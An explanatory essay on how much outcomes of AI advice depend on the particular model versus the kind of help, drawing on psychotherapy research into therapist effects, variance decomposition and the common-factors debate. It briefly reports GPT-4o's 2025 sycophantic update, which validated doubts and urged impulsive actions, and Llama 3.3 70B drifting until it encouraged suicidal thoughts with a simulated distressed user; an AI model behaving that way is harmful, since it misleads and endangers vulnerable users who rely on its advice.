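# How much the particular AI model matters compared with the kind of help it gives

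## What is being compared: the model, the kind of help, and the user

AI chat systems advise people on their health, work and relationships. Some of this advice helps and some does harm. The result may depend on the particular AI model, which might, for example, be too quick to agree or too cautious to be useful. It may also depend on the kind of help, because some kinds go badly whichever model gives them. Psychotherapy researchers have argued for decades about how much the therapist matters compared with the treatment, and most of the methods for comparing AI models with kinds of help come from them.

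Suppose Dana and Chris each have a partner who goes silent for days after an argument. Dana describes this to one model and asks how to bring it up. Chris describes it to a different model and also asks whether the partner has a personality disorder. A month later, Dana's relationship has improved and Chris's has got worse.

Chris's model may give worse advice than Dana's about everything. Or diagnosing an absent partner from one side of the story may have been a mistake with either model. Perhaps Chris's model is fine in general but bad at diagnosis. Or perhaps Chris's relationship was in more trouble from the start. We can't tell which explanation is right from two conversations, or even from two million if everyone who wants a diagnosis goes to Chris's model.

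### The terms

Here, "model" means a large language model (a program trained on a huge body of text to produce more text) in the form people use. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve models, treating each as the combination of its architecture, training, default settings and provider's infrastructure.

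"Model" has to mean a particular version here, because the system behind a brand name changes. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model in ChatGPT, and the update made it noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions among the results. The company began withdrawing the update three days later, so a regular user could have taken advice from two rather different versions in one week under the same name. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that GPT-4o had gone through five major updates since its launch.

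Much of the difference between versions of a model comes from post-training, which follows the main training on text and shapes how the model behaves. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes post-training as teaching a system that can play any character to play one in particular, a helpful AI assistant. Developers do this with examples of good conversations, rewards based on people's ratings, and written principles.

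The result is a character, meaning a stable manner across conversations, such as warmth, caution or readiness to agree. Models differ in this. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) put more than 300,000 requests to twelve models from four companies, each written to force a choice between two values. The answers diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of them. Claude models leaned towards ethical responsibility, Gemini towards emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok towards efficiency. Newer models have since overtaken all twelve, and an AI judge did the scoring, but the study is still good evidence that character varies systematically between models. It compared only the text of the answers, so it doesn't show whether anybody fared better or worse as a result.

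A model effect is the systematic difference in outcome between models that give the same kind of help to comparable users. Possible causes include the model's character and its competence.

The kind of help consists of a request and a method, whichever model gives it. The request is what the user asks about and wants from the conversation, such as a diagnosis, reassurance or a decision. The method is the technique that someone has told the model to use, such as a school of therapy or a way of persuading. Dana and Chris made different requests. They would also have received different methods if one app had told its model to follow cognitive behavioural therapy and the other had told its model just to listen. The user is the person asking and everything about them, including how bad their problem already is.

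| Psychotherapy research | Research on AI advice |
|---|---|
| Therapist | Model |
| Treatment | Kind of help |
| Patient | User |
| Therapist effect: systematic differences in patient outcome between therapists | Model effect |

The parallel with therapy is good enough to borrow methods from, but it has weak spots. One is that a model reaches far more people than a therapist does. *Differential between-therapist effects in more versus less standardized therapies for depression* (Mehta, Constantino and colleagues, 2024) studied 59 therapists who had treated about four patients each, whereas ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the sycophancy episode. A trait that would harm a handful of a therapist's patients can reach a large share of a model's users within days. Another is that researchers can assign a method to an AI conversation, as they assign treatments in a therapy trial,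 but the request comes from the user. Chris wanted a diagnosis, and that wish may itself have been a sign of how things were at home.

### Instructions: part of the help or part of the model?

Written instructions are hard to place in this scheme. Companies and app developers usually put a text called a system prompt before the conversation, with instructions for how the model should behave. It is much like a treatment manual, which *Orthogonal Factorial Designs for Trials of Therapist-Delivered Interventions* (Walwyn, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes as setting out the behaviours that are mandatory, optional and prohibited for a therapist. On that basis, a system prompt could count as part of the kind of help, but it may also change the model's character, whereas a therapist who uses a manual remains the same person.

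Lu and colleagues instructed three openly available models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the models' internal activity in each. The main direction along which the roles differed ran from sober, assistant-like figures to fantastical ones, and the default assistant sat close to the sober end. Both instructions and the conversation itself moved a model along this line. Coding and how-to questions kept the models near their default, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own workings drew them away from it. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress (a language model playing a person who seeks help), Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. The kind of help requested can therefore change the character that responds, so the effects of the model and the kind of help can't be cleanly separated.

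Manuals and prompts can also have opposite effects on how much therapists or models differ. According to Crits-Christoph and Mintz (1991), in *Implications of Therapist Effects for the Design and Analysis of Comparative Studies*, psychotherapy researchers adopted manuals partly to make therapists more alike. The later outcome studies they reanalysed showed smaller differences between therapists, which they tentatively attributed to manuals and to better selection, training and supervision. Haase and colleagues found the reverse with one of their prompts, which asked models for uses of a plastic bottle. When the prompt opened by calling the model the most creative person on the planet, the variance between models tripled, from 0.037 to 0.112, because some models responded to the description and others barely did. Listing uses for a bottle is very different from counselling, but the result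 shows that we can't assume a shared instruction makes models interchangeable.

After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to steer the model away from flattery by changing both its training, which alters the model itself, and its system prompts, which are text given to the model before a conversation. The system prompt is easier to lose than the training. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026), system-level instructions anchored a persona robustly, and without them its continuity depended on how the conversation went afterwards.

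One workable rule is to classify an instruction by what it does. Text that the provider attaches to every conversation counts as part of the model, since no one uses the model without it. Text that tells the model which steps to take with a user, such as asking about sleep and then setting homework, is method. Text that tells the model to be warmer or less agreeable changes its character, even without retraining. Many real prompts do two of these things at once. "You are a compassionate CBT therapist" specifies both a temperament and a technique, so a study that uses it can't show which of them produced the result. Rewording alone doesn't create a new method. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, treats a paraphrase as a different instrument if it adds a criterion, but not if it only reorders the text.

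Training can also blur the boundary between the model and the kind of help, by teaching the model a method. In *The Thinking Therapist* (2025), differently trained models all delivered acceptance and commitment therapy, a form of talking therapy. The type of model explained 14.8% of the variation in how faithfully they delivered it, and the type of model and the patient's profile together explained 28.1%. These figures are for fidelity to the therapy, not patients' recovery. The 14.8% is a model effect because the therapy was the same throughout, but the training had changed the models' skill at that particular method.

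### An equation for outcomes

With the terms in place, the outcome of a conversation breaks down like this:

outcome = average + model + kind of help + (model × kind of help) + user + remainder

In symbols, for user $u$ who gets kind of help $k$ from model $m$:

$$Y_{mku} = \mu + M_m + K_k + (MK)_{mk} + U_u + e_{mku}$$

Every term after the average is a deviation from it. If outcomes average 52 on a 100-point scale, and users of model A average 56 over all kinds of help, then A's own term is +4. The bracketed term is the interaction. It covers the case in which the best model depends on the kind of help, so that adding the model's usual advantage to the help's usual advantage gives the wrong answer for that pair. (Some models may also suit some users better than others, which would need a further term.)

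The remainder covers all other variation, including chance. Chance matters more with language models than one might expect, because the same model gives different answers to the same prompt. Haase and colleagues used nearly the same equation, without the user term because no people took part, and ran each of their twelve models a hundred times on each of ten prompts. Variation between runs of the same model on the same prompt made up 10.56% of the variance in how original the ideas were and 33.70% of the variance in how many there were. When each user has only one conversation, the data can't separate this chance variation from the effects of the user's own circumstances.

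### Crossed and nested designs

Whether a study can estimate the separate terms depends on who gave what. In a crossed design every model gives every kind of help. In a nested design each model gives only one kind. Here are invented results from a nested study, with average outcomes out of 100 and so many comparable users that chance plays no part:

| | Talking the problem through | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
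| Model A | 60 | ? |
| Model B | ? | 44 |

Model A's users scored 60 on talking and model B's scored 44 on diagnosis. Explaining this 16-point gap requires the scores for the two missing combinations. If A would also have scored 60 on diagnosis, and B 44 on talking, the gap would be due entirely to the models. If A would have scored 44 on diagnosis and B 60 on talking, it would be due entirely to the kind of help. If both missing scores were 52, the model and the kind of help would each account for 8 points. If both were 44, the two would interact, since only A on talking would score above 44.

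More data from the same two cells won't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the kind of help. The gap between those cells always equals the average difference between the models plus the average difference between the kinds of help, because the interaction cancels out. The study found a gap of 16 points, which fits any two differences that add up to 16, even if one is negative. For example, model A could be 34 points better than B while talking things through was 18 points worse than diagnosis. A crossed study resolves the ambiguity by filling in the missing cells.

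Both designs are common in psychotherapy. Walwyn and colleagues describe PRaCTICED, a trial in Sheffield, England, that compared counselling for depression with cognitive behavioural therapy in 510 patients. The trial was nested because, as in routine practice, counsellors gave one treatment and different therapists gave the other. An earlier Sheffield project was crossed because its five therapists each delivered both therapies, to patients at three levels of severity.

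A nested study with several therapists per treatment is better than the table above because it shows how much therapists differ within a treatment. The analyst then has to judge the gap between treatments against the differences between therapists, so how much the study can show depends more on the number of therapists than on the number of patients. Crits-Christoph and Mintz reviewed 140 treatment comparisons from the 1980s and found that most had not done this. Twenty-six used a single therapist (or pair), or one per treatment, which left therapist and treatment "inherently confounded", and 77 of the remaining 114 did not account for the therapist at all.

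They also simulated how often ignoring the therapists leads to false positives. The simulated data contained no treatment effect, so a standard test should have given a false positive 5% of the time. With eight patients per therapist, and therapists responsible for 15% of the variance, ignoring the therapists raised that rate to 23%. With fifteen patients per therapist and 25% of the variance, it was 52%. The error grows with the number of patients per therapist, and a study of AI advice can easily have thousands of conversations per model. The risk is therefore much greater for anyone who compares two kinds of help, each from its own model, and counts every conversation as independent evidence.

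### Variance shares and what they amount to

Researchers usually report the size of each term as a variance share, which is the variance from that source divided by the total variance. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance. In *The Relationship Between Therapist Effects and Therapy Delivery Factors*, for example, the variance in patients' improvement was 2.117 between therapists and 34.641 between patients, for a total of 36.758. The therapists' share was therefore 2.117 / 36.758, or 5.8%.

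Shares of this size look negligible largely because variance is measured in squared units. Taking the square root returns to the scale of the outcome itself. If providers account for a share $s$ of the variance, the standard deviation of their effects is $\sqrt{s}$ times the overall standard deviation, and the gap between a provider one standard deviation above average and one the same distance below is $2\sqrt{s}$ overall standard deviations. For a share of 5%, about the average for human therapists, the gap is about 0.45 standard deviations. In the example with the 5.8% share, the average patient improved by 7.8 points. Patients of a therapist one standard deviation above the mean would improve by about 9.3 points on average, and patients of a therapist equally far below by about 6.4.

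Comparisons of treatments tend to come in another currency, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations, usually written $d$. With two groups of equal size, each sits $d/2$ from the common mean, so the variance between them is $d^2/4$. Taking the variance within groups as 1, the share is

$$s = \frac{d^2/4}{1 + d^2/4} = \frac{d^2}{d^2 + 4}$$

A difference of 0.2 gives 0.04 / 4.04, which is about 1%.

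| Variance share | Gap in outcome, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 |
| 5% | 0.45 |
| 10% | 0.63 |
| 25% | 1.00 |

The table lets readers compare a therapist share of 5% with a treatment difference of 0.2 on a common scale, where the therapists' 0.45 is more than twice as large. People in this field often compare the 5% and the 0.2 directly and conclude that treatment matters more. (Average differences between established types of therapy are small, according to the meta-analyses cited in *The specificity of psychotherapeutic competence*.) The conversion also works for interactions, which can be the largest item. In *Heterogeneity of Treatment Outcomes Across Therapists and Sites*, a depression trial run at several clinics, therapists accounted for 1.1% of the variance, a standard deviation of about 1 point on the depression scale. The advantage of one treatment over the other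 varied from clinic to clinic by about 3.4 points, a share of 12.5%, though all these figures were highly uncertain.

### Shares depend on what the study sampled

The share of variance attributed to the model or the kind of help depends on which models, requests and users are studied. Suppose four models have effects of −5, −1, +1 and +5 points on the outcome, and four kinds of help have the same four effects. The models and kinds of help don't interact, and users and chance together contribute a variance of 74. One team studies the two middling models (−1 and +1) with the two most extreme kinds of help (−5 and +5). The models contribute a variance of 1 and the kinds of help 25, for a total of 100, so the model accounts for 1% of the variance and the kind of help for 25%. A second team studies the two extreme models with the two middling kinds of help and finds 25% for the model and 1% for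 the kind of help. Both teams calculated correctly, and their results differ only because they selected different models and kinds of help.

Real data show this pattern. In *Heterogeneity in Patient-Reported Outcomes following Low-Intensity Mental Health Interventions*, which studied brief, light-touch help, therapists accounted for only about 1% of the variance. Mehta and colleagues estimated that therapists accounted for 2–6% when they followed a tightly structured therapy and 10–16% when they gave a looser one, although the difference was statistically significant on only one of three outcome measures. Johns et al., in *A systematic review of therapist effects*, conclude that a single overall figure may lack precision and that separate figures for each clinical setting might be better.

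The choice of outcome matters as much, because a method can account for much of the variance only in an outcome it tries to change. In the plastic-bottle experiment, the prompt accounted for 36.43% of the variance in originality and the model for 40.94%. For the number of ideas, the same prompts accounted for 4.22% and the models for 51.25%. None of the prompts had asked for more or fewer ideas, so there was little reason to expect them to affect that number.

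Kishore points out that a researcher can treat the models in a study as the only ones of interest, or as a sample from all the models that might have done the job. Generalizing beyond the models studied requires including more of them, because three or four give only a very rough estimate of how much models vary.

### Dividing variance and finding causes

The deepest objection to variance shares comes from genetics, where they had long been used to ask how much of a trait is due to genes and how much to environment. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, argued that the method can't answer that question. When two bricklayers work on the same wall, the number of bricks each has laid is a fair measure of his contribution. But when one man makes the mortar and his partner does all the bricklaying, comparing the amount of mortar with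 the amount of brick can't show who contributed more. In the second case the causes work jointly, so there is no separate amount for each. Advice is mostly like the second case, because a warm manner has no effect without a request to respond to, and a method has no effect until a model carries it out.

Statisticians avoid this problem by dividing up the variation in outcomes instead of the outcomes themselves, using an equation of the same form as the one above. Lewontin objected that this replaces the original question with a different one. The shares depend on which genes and environments are common in the population at the time, so they can't predict what would follow from changing either. Even when a trait's heritability is 100%, meaning all its variation comes from genes, a simple change of environment can still transform it.

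The invented table shows that the share of variance due to the kind of help does not predict how the variance would change if every user got the same kind. In the version with 60 for model A on talking and 44 everywhere else, the variance across the four cells is 48, split equally between the model, the kind of help and their interaction, at 16 each. Giving every user the same kind of help would not necessarily remove even the third due to the kind of help. If everyone gets a diagnosis, the variance falls to zero, but if everyone talks the problem through, it rises to 64, because the two models differ only on talking.

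Lewontin wanted to replace these shares with the norm of reaction, a full record of how each genotype turns out in each environment. For AI advice, that would be the completed table, with an outcome for every pairing of model and kind of help. Shares can stand in for the table only when the effects add up, so that the differences between models are the same for every kind of help. Lewontin thought researchers assumed that effects add up far more often than they showed it.

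The same article describes a problem that also applies to records of ordinary use. Genotypes can be unevenly distributed across environments, as when animals that tolerate heat badly seek out cool places. The equation then attributes to genes what came about through a longer chain of events. Similarly, if a model gets a reputation for kindness, lonely people may choose it, and their worse outcomes will look like the model's fault in the data.

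Northcott extended the critique and called analysis of variance ill-suited to measuring the relative strength of causes. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objected that Lewontin's own examples conflate effects with measurable factors. The same distinction applies when comparing AI models. A 4-point advantage for users of model A is an effect, while asking two questions before advising is a factor that someone could measure and change. Dividing up the variance cannot identify that factor from the effect.

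The simple analysis of variance can be useful for AI advice, though Lewontin went on to say that it had no use at all in human genetics. For example, a clinic might have to pick one of five models next month for the patients and requests it already gets. A crossed comparison on those patients and requests would answer that local question, but only until the next model update.

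## How much outcomes differ between human therapists

Some therapists get better results than others. In large studies, the therapist accounts for about 5% of the variance in patients' outcomes, but estimates from individual studies range from 0 to 55%.

The earliest comparison that Johns et al. mention is a 1974 study by Ricks of the adult outcomes of disturbed adolescents treated by two therapists. Four of one therapist's 15 patients developed schizophrenia as adults, compared with 11 of the other's 13. The adolescents called the first therapist "supershrink", while the second had become depressed and had little energy for the most disturbed cases. With only 28 patients, we can't tell how much of the gap came from luck or from one therapist having harder cases, and two therapists are too few to establish how much therapists differ in general.

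### Estimates from trials and from ordinary care

*Meta‐Analysis of Therapist Effects in Psychotherapy Outcome Studies* (Crits-Christoph, Baranackie and colleagues, 1991) gave the first overall figure for how much outcomes differ between therapists. Across 27 treatment groups from 15 outcome studies, differences between therapists accounted for an average of 8.6% of the variance in outcomes, with a range of 0 to nearly 50% across the groups.

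Much of that range probably comes from small numbers of patients per therapist. A therapist whose only three patients all happen to recover looks very effective. In a Dutch trial of behaviour therapy for compulsive hair-pulling, which Mehta and colleagues cite, five therapists saw an average of 2.5 patients each, and estimates of the therapist effect ran from 0 to 35%.

*Estimating Variability in Outcomes Attributable to Therapists* (Wampold and Brown, 2005) used the records of 6,146 patients and about 581 therapists from an American managed-care company, which organises mental health care for insured patients. Patients completed a 30-item questionnaire about their distress, relationships and everyday functioning at the start of therapy and again later. On the final scores alone, the variance was 24.53 between therapists and 288.59 between patients, so the therapists' share was 7.8%. But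 patients were not assigned to therapists at random, and some therapists started with worse-off patients. These starting differences accounted for most of the variance between therapists, which fell to 8.47 when Wampold and Brown adjusted for each patient's first score. The therapists' share fell to about 5%.

A 2013 review by Baldwin and Imel, which Johns et al. set out to update, pooled 46 studies and also found that therapists accounted for 5% of the variance in outcomes. The figure was about 3% in the 29 trials and 7% in the 17 studies of routine care. Most people would expect it to be lower in trials, because the researchers select, train and supervise the therapists and check that they follow the protocol. But the median study had only nine therapists.

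Johns et al. added 20 studies from 2012 to 2016, which were much larger (a median of 57.5 therapists), and the average therapist effect was again 5%. This time the effect was larger in trials than in routine care, at 8% to 17% depending on how the reviewers weighted the trials. The reversal is weak evidence because it rests on three trials. One used three nurses and found no effect, another found 11%, and the third found 29% with ten therapists, but that effect disappeared when the analysts left one therapist out. Across all 20 studies, those with fewer therapists tended to report larger effects (a rank correlation of −0.67), and the reviewers suspected that large effects from small samples were over-reported. The 8.6% from 1991 is therefore probably somewhat high.

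Trials can also show a larger therapist share than routine care because their patients are more alike. A trial that admits only people with one diagnosis, no suicidal thoughts and few other problems has less variation between patients, so the same differences between therapists make up more of the total variation. Wampold and Brown offer this as an explanation for why some trials found larger shares than they did. If the variance between their patients had been half as large and the therapists had differed just as much, the therapists' share would have been 8.47 / (8.47 + 74.88), or 10% instead of 5%.

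### One service in detail

Saxon, Firth and Barkham, in *The Relationship Between Therapist Effects and Therapy Delivery Factors*, studied 4,034 patients and 61 therapists in one English city's therapy service, with at least 20 patients per therapist. Therapists accounted for 5.8% of the variation in outcomes after adjusting for patients' condition at the start. This share is calculated from a variance between therapists of 2.117, with a standard error of about 0.5, so it could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

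Only 18 of the 61 therapists were reliably different from the average, 10 below it and 8 above. The other 43 were not necessarily equally good. The average caseload was 66 patients, and chance alone gives the mean of 66 patients a standard deviation of √(34.641 / 66), or 0.72 points on the depression scale. A therapist therefore has to be about 1.4 points from the average to be reliably different, which is almost exactly one standard deviation of the therapist effect (√2.117 = 1.46). If therapists follow a normal distribution, about a third of them, or roughly 20 of 61, are at least that far from the average. The 18 observed is close to the number one would expect if therapists vary along a continuous scale, although Saxon and colleagues describe the best and worst therapists as two distinct groups.

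On average, 64% of patients recovered with the above-average therapists and 26% with the below-average ones. Recovery meant an improvement too large to be measurement error and a final score below the clinical cut-off. Some of this gap must be due to luck, because the researchers sorted the therapists by the same outcomes they then compared.

Wampold and Brown avoided this problem by ranking therapists on how their earlier patients did and then looking at how their later patients did. Among the 73 therapists with at least 18 patients, the later patients of the top quarter improved by 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.20 for those of the bottom quarter. The proportions who reliably improved were 35% and 22%. A therapist's record therefore helps predict how the next patient will do, although most of the top therapists' later patients didn't reliably improve.

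### Two analyses of the same depression trial

In 2006 two teams reanalysed the same American trial and disagreed about how much outcomes differed between therapists. The trial, the National Institute of Mental Health's Treatment of Depression Collaborative Research Program, had compared cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which works on patients' thoughts and habits, with interpersonal therapy, which works on their relationships. Kim, Wampold and Bolt (2006), in *Therapist effects in psychotherapy*, concluded that therapists accounted for about 8% of the variance in outcomes. Irene Elkin, who had coordinated the trial, and three colleagues found virtually no significant therapist effects. Both teams used multilevel models, which separate the variance between therapists from the variance between each therapist's patients.

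The 8% is an average of many estimates, which varied a lot with the method of analysis. They depended on the outcome measure and on whether the analysis included all 119 patients whom the trial had assigned to the two therapies or only the 86 who completed treatment. They also depended on whether a good therapist's advantage had to be the same for mildly and severely depressed patients or could vary with severity. The table gives Kim and colleagues' results for the Hamilton scale, on which a clinician rates depression, and the average over all four of their measures. Where the advantage could vary, the figures are for a patient of average severity.

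| Patients counted | Therapist's advantage | Hamilton scale | Average of four measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All assigned | Same at every severity | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| All assigned | Can vary with severity | 1.5% | 6.3% |
| Completers only | Same at every severity | 6.9% | 7.7% |
| Completers only | Can vary with severity | 12.3% | 10.6% |

On the Hamilton scale, the same trial gives an estimate of about 1% or about 12%, depending on the analysis. Kim and colleagues argue that the higher figures for completers make sense because therapists have less influence on people who leave. But keeping patients in treatment is part of a therapist's job, and Elkin's team saw signs that a few therapists were unusually good or bad at it. An analysis of completers doesn't measure that skill, and it may overrate therapists whose patients drop out when they are doing badly.

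The teams also disagreed about how to interpret uncertain results. Elkin's team emphasised the lack of significant effects, while Kim's emphasised the size of the estimates. With only 17 therapists, even a fairly large effect could easily miss statistical significance, and only one of the eight estimates in Kim and colleagues' simpler model reached it. Johns et al. cite the two analyses as an example of how the statistical approach can change the result. The trial seems too small to settle the matter, and its estimates are compatible with the 5% from larger studies.

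An effect can matter even when it isn't statistically significant. Among the 33 most severely depressed patients who completed treatment, interpersonal therapy had seemed to work better than CBT, and the choice of therapy accounted for 6% of the variance in outcomes. When Kim and colleagues added therapists to the analysis, therapists accounted for 12% and the choice of therapy for none. The therapist effect was far from significant (p = 0.35), but including it removed the apparent advantage of interpersonal therapy.

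### Harder cases, longer therapy and the choice of outcome

The therapist seems to matter more when the patient is worse off. In an English study that Johns et al. describe, therapists' share of the variation in outcomes rose from 1% to 10% with the severity of patients' problems. The share also differed between settings. When the reviewers weighted studies by patients per therapist, it was 2.7% in university counselling centres, 4.8% in primary care and 15% in specialist services. However, the specialist figure comes from only two studies, with an average of 17.5 therapists, and small studies tend to give large estimates. Kim and colleagues suggest that severe depression is more challenging to treat, and that better therapists handle the challenge better.

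In Saxon and colleagues' data, therapists' share of the variation in outcomes rose with the length of therapy, from 2% for patients who had two sessions to about 40% for those who had twenty. The 40% is very rough because few patients stayed that long. Those long cases may also have been the difficult ones, since the service normally offered 8 to 12 sessions and therapists had to agree any extension in supervision. The share was 11.2% among patients who completed therapy, but there was no significant therapist effect among those who dropped out. Saxon and colleagues had only first and last scores, so they couldn't tell whether the differences between therapists' results grew gradually over the sessions.

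How much therapists seem to differ can depend on which outcome is measured, even with the same patients and therapists. In one study of American students reviewed by Johns et al., therapists accounted for less than 1% of the variance in well-being, 4.6% in symptoms and 7.5% in how well the students were coping with life. The reviewers think that therapists differ more on complex problems, but they also note that the well-being scale had only three questions. A short, unreliable scale adds noise to the total variance, which makes the therapists' share look smaller.

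In the 1991 meta-analysis, groups of more experienced therapists showed smaller differences between therapists, but experienced therapists may not be more effective. When Wampold and Brown took account of therapists' age, gender, degree and years of practice, one at a time, the therapists' share of the variation in outcomes stayed between 4.9% and 6.0%, so none of these characteristics explained who got good results.

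### Standardisation

In the 1991 meta-analysis, differences between therapists were also smaller in studies that used treatment manuals, the counterpart of system prompts. But those studies may have differed from the others in many other ways. A trial in Amsterdam gives a closer comparison because it tested a tightly structured therapy and a looser one on similar patients.

The trial randomly assigned adults with major depression to 16 sessions of either CBT or psychodynamic therapy. The CBT manual specified what should happen in each session, including homework. The psychodynamic manual gave therapists principles for exploring the relationship patterns behind a patient's depression and left them freer to decide how to proceed. Patients did about equally well in the two therapies. Mehta and colleagues then estimated the therapist effect separately for each therapy, using data from 254 patients,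 24 CBT therapists and 35 psychodynamic therapists.

| Outcome | Therapists' share in CBT | Therapists' share in psychodynamic therapy | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, rated by a clinician | 2% | 16% | 0.004 |
| Depression, rated by the patient | 6% | 16% | 0.22 |
| General distress, rated by the patient | 4% | 10% | 0.27 |

The average patient started at about 23.5 points on the clinician's scale. The variance between therapists on that scale was 1.04 in CBT and 8.75 in psychodynamic therapy, so the standard deviations were about 1 and 3 points. Patients of a good CBT therapist (one standard deviation above average) would end up about 2 points better off than patients of a poor one (one standard deviation below). In psychodynamic therapy, the gap would be about 6 points.

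All three differences are in the same direction, but only the first is statistically significant. Sample size may explain this, because clinicians rated all 254 patients, while the two outcomes that patients rated themselves covered 193 and 169. Even the difference in clinicians' ratings is imprecise, at 14 percentage points with an interval from 3 to 29.

It is less certain that standardisation was the cause. Each therapist gave only one of the therapies, so the two groups of therapists may have differed to begin with. All the CBT therapists were psychologists, for instance, while 23 of the 35 psychodynamic therapists were psychiatrists or psychiatry residents. Nobody formally checked how closely the therapists followed their manuals. Mehta and colleagues also point out that psychodynamic therapy relies on the relationship between patient and therapist, so the individual therapist might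 matter more even if its manual were just as strict.

If standardisation did narrow the range of outcomes, a detailed manual might have helped weak therapists by giving them a clear plan and a convincing explanation to offer patients. It might also have held back strong therapists, who do well because they adapt to each patient. Both could have happened, since average results were similar in the two therapies. A patient who can't tell which therapists are good might still prefer the structured therapy, because it carries less risk of a very poor result.

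Evidence from elsewhere is mixed on whether manuals make therapists more alike. In *Heterogeneity of Treatment Outcomes Across Therapists and Sites*, Petter and colleagues analysed a German trial in which 79 therapists at nine clinics gave 255 chronically depressed patients one of two therapies, both with manuals and supervision. Therapists accounted for 1.1% of the variance in outcomes, which is consistent with such an effect. But each therapist had only about three patients and the interval runs from 0.0% to 8.1%, so the result is also compatible with the usual 5%. Johns et al. describe a study of CBT for chronic fatigue syndrome in which the therapists all had a manual and still accounted for 21% of the variance in fatigue.

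Guided self-help is about as standardised as help from a person gets, because the practitioner mainly supports the patient through prepared material. Guided internet therapy is much the same, with the material online. Johns et al. cover three studies of practitioners who gave this kind of brief, low-intensity help in English services, and the estimates were about 1%, 6–7% and 9–11%. The first two came from very similar services that used the same outcome measures. The study that found 1% included scores from every session and did not control for how severe patients' problems were at the start. Johns et al. think this explains the low figure better than the mildness of the cases does. If they are right, practitioners can differ about as much as ordinary therapists do even when much of the content comes from prepared material.

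Outcomes still vary when no therapist delivers the treatment. Petter and colleagues cite a trial of a technology-based treatment for substance use in which the clinic where patients received it accounted for 6.7% of the variance in outcomes.

### What this predicts for AI models

If AI models resemble therapists in this respect, giving several models the same detailed procedure should make their users' outcomes more similar. The choice of model should matter most when the instructions are loose, the user's problem is serious and the contact is long. A comparison based on single short chats about mild problems could therefore miss differences between models that matter to the people most at risk.

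The prediction is about instructions that fix the method, such as which questions to ask and in what order. An instruction about character could make models differ more, as praise for their creativity did in the plastic-bottle experiment. A detailed method will make models more alike only if they can all follow it. If strong models carry out a procedure well and weak ones garble it, the procedure would add a difference in skill that wasn't there under looser instructions.

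A smaller model effect wouldn't necessarily mean better advice, either. In the Amsterdam study, therapists' results varied less in CBT, but the average patient did no better. A developer who gives every model the same strict script might prevent some of the worst conversations but also lose some of the best, and the size of the model effect alone wouldn't show whether users had benefited overall.

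## Whether the kind of therapy matters: the common-factors debate

Very different therapies often produce similar outcomes, as in the Amsterdam trial, and psychotherapy researchers have argued about why since the 1930s. Some think therapies work mainly through common factors, the ingredients they all share, such as a good working relationship and the expectation of getting better. Others think therapies work mainly through specific factors, such as CBT's exercises for changing unhelpful thoughts, and that several sets of techniques happen to work about equally well.

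### The Dodo bird verdict

In 1936 the psychologist Saul Rosenzweig observed that psychoanalysis, treatment by persuasion and Christian Science each had notable successes. Their theories contradicted one another, so a cure couldn't show that the theory behind it was true. Rosenzweig suspected that the factors that made different therapies work had more in common than the factors their proponents believed in. His paper opens with a line from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, which the Dodo declares after a race: "Everybody has won, and all must have prizes". In 1975 Luborsky, Singer and Luborsky reviewed studies that compared therapies, found generally similar outcomes and used the same line in their subtitle. The claim that all therapies work about equally well became known as the Dodo bird verdict.

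In *Are All Psychotherapies Equivalent?* (1986), Stiles, Shapiro and Elliott distinguished three claims: that therapies have the same outcomes, that they have the same content, and that they work by the same mechanism. They rejected the second as an explanation for equal outcomes, because therapists from different schools do different things in sessions. In one study of prominent therapists from three schools, 80–90% of what they said followed the rules of their own school, and those rules differed sharply.

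By then, reviewers had begun to replace counts of significant results with meta-analysis, which averages effect sizes across studies. In 1977 Smith and Glass used it to compare types of therapy and found negligible differences. But most of their comparisons were between therapies tested in separate studies, with different patients and measures. Some later meta-analyses also included treatments that researchers had devised only as weak comparisons.

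Wampold, Mondin and colleagues (1997), in *A Meta-Analysis of Outcome Studies Comparing Bona Fide Psychotherapies*, tried to avoid both problems. They included only studies that directly compared two therapies, and only therapies that were meant to work. To qualify, a therapy needed a trained therapist who adapted it to the patient, and features such as a manual or an established theory. They found 277 comparisons in six journals from 1970 to 1995.

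Whether a difference between therapy A and therapy B is positive or negative depends on which comes first, so a simple average of the differences would be arbitrary. Wampold and colleagues therefore gave each difference a random sign and examined the spread. If all the therapies were equally good, the differences should scatter around zero only as much as chance produces. There should be more large differences in both directions if some therapies were better. The statistic for scatter was 241, when chance alone would give about 276, so there was no sign of real differences.

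They also made every difference positive and averaged them, which gave 0.19 standard deviations, or 0.21 in the version that allowed for overlap between comparisons. They treated 0.21 as an upper limit, because chance differences can't cancel out when they all count as positive. The limit is generous because, with 26 patients in each group and no real difference between the therapies, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.22 on a single measure.

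Later studies didn't find larger differences between therapies than earlier ones, as they should have if better research methods were uncovering real differences. Very different therapies also didn't differ more in outcome than similar ones. But the result describes the 277 comparisons as a whole, so a few real differences could have gone unnoticed. Behavioural and cognitive therapies were also over-represented. Wampold and colleagues warned that their finding of comparable average outcomes didn't show that the therapies were interchangeable for every patient.

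### From equal outcomes to common factors

The argument that many people draw from these results has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Established therapies produce about equal outcomes.
2. If specific factors did most of the work, outcomes would differ.
3. So common factors do most of the work.

Bruce Wampold's contextual model is the most developed account of how common factors might help patients. Therapist and patient first form a basic bond, and therapy then helps in three ways. The patient has a genuine relationship with someone who cares. The therapist offers a believable explanation of the problem and a way to deal with it, which gives the patient hope. And the techniques lead the patient to do healthy things, such as seeing friends or questioning harsh thoughts.

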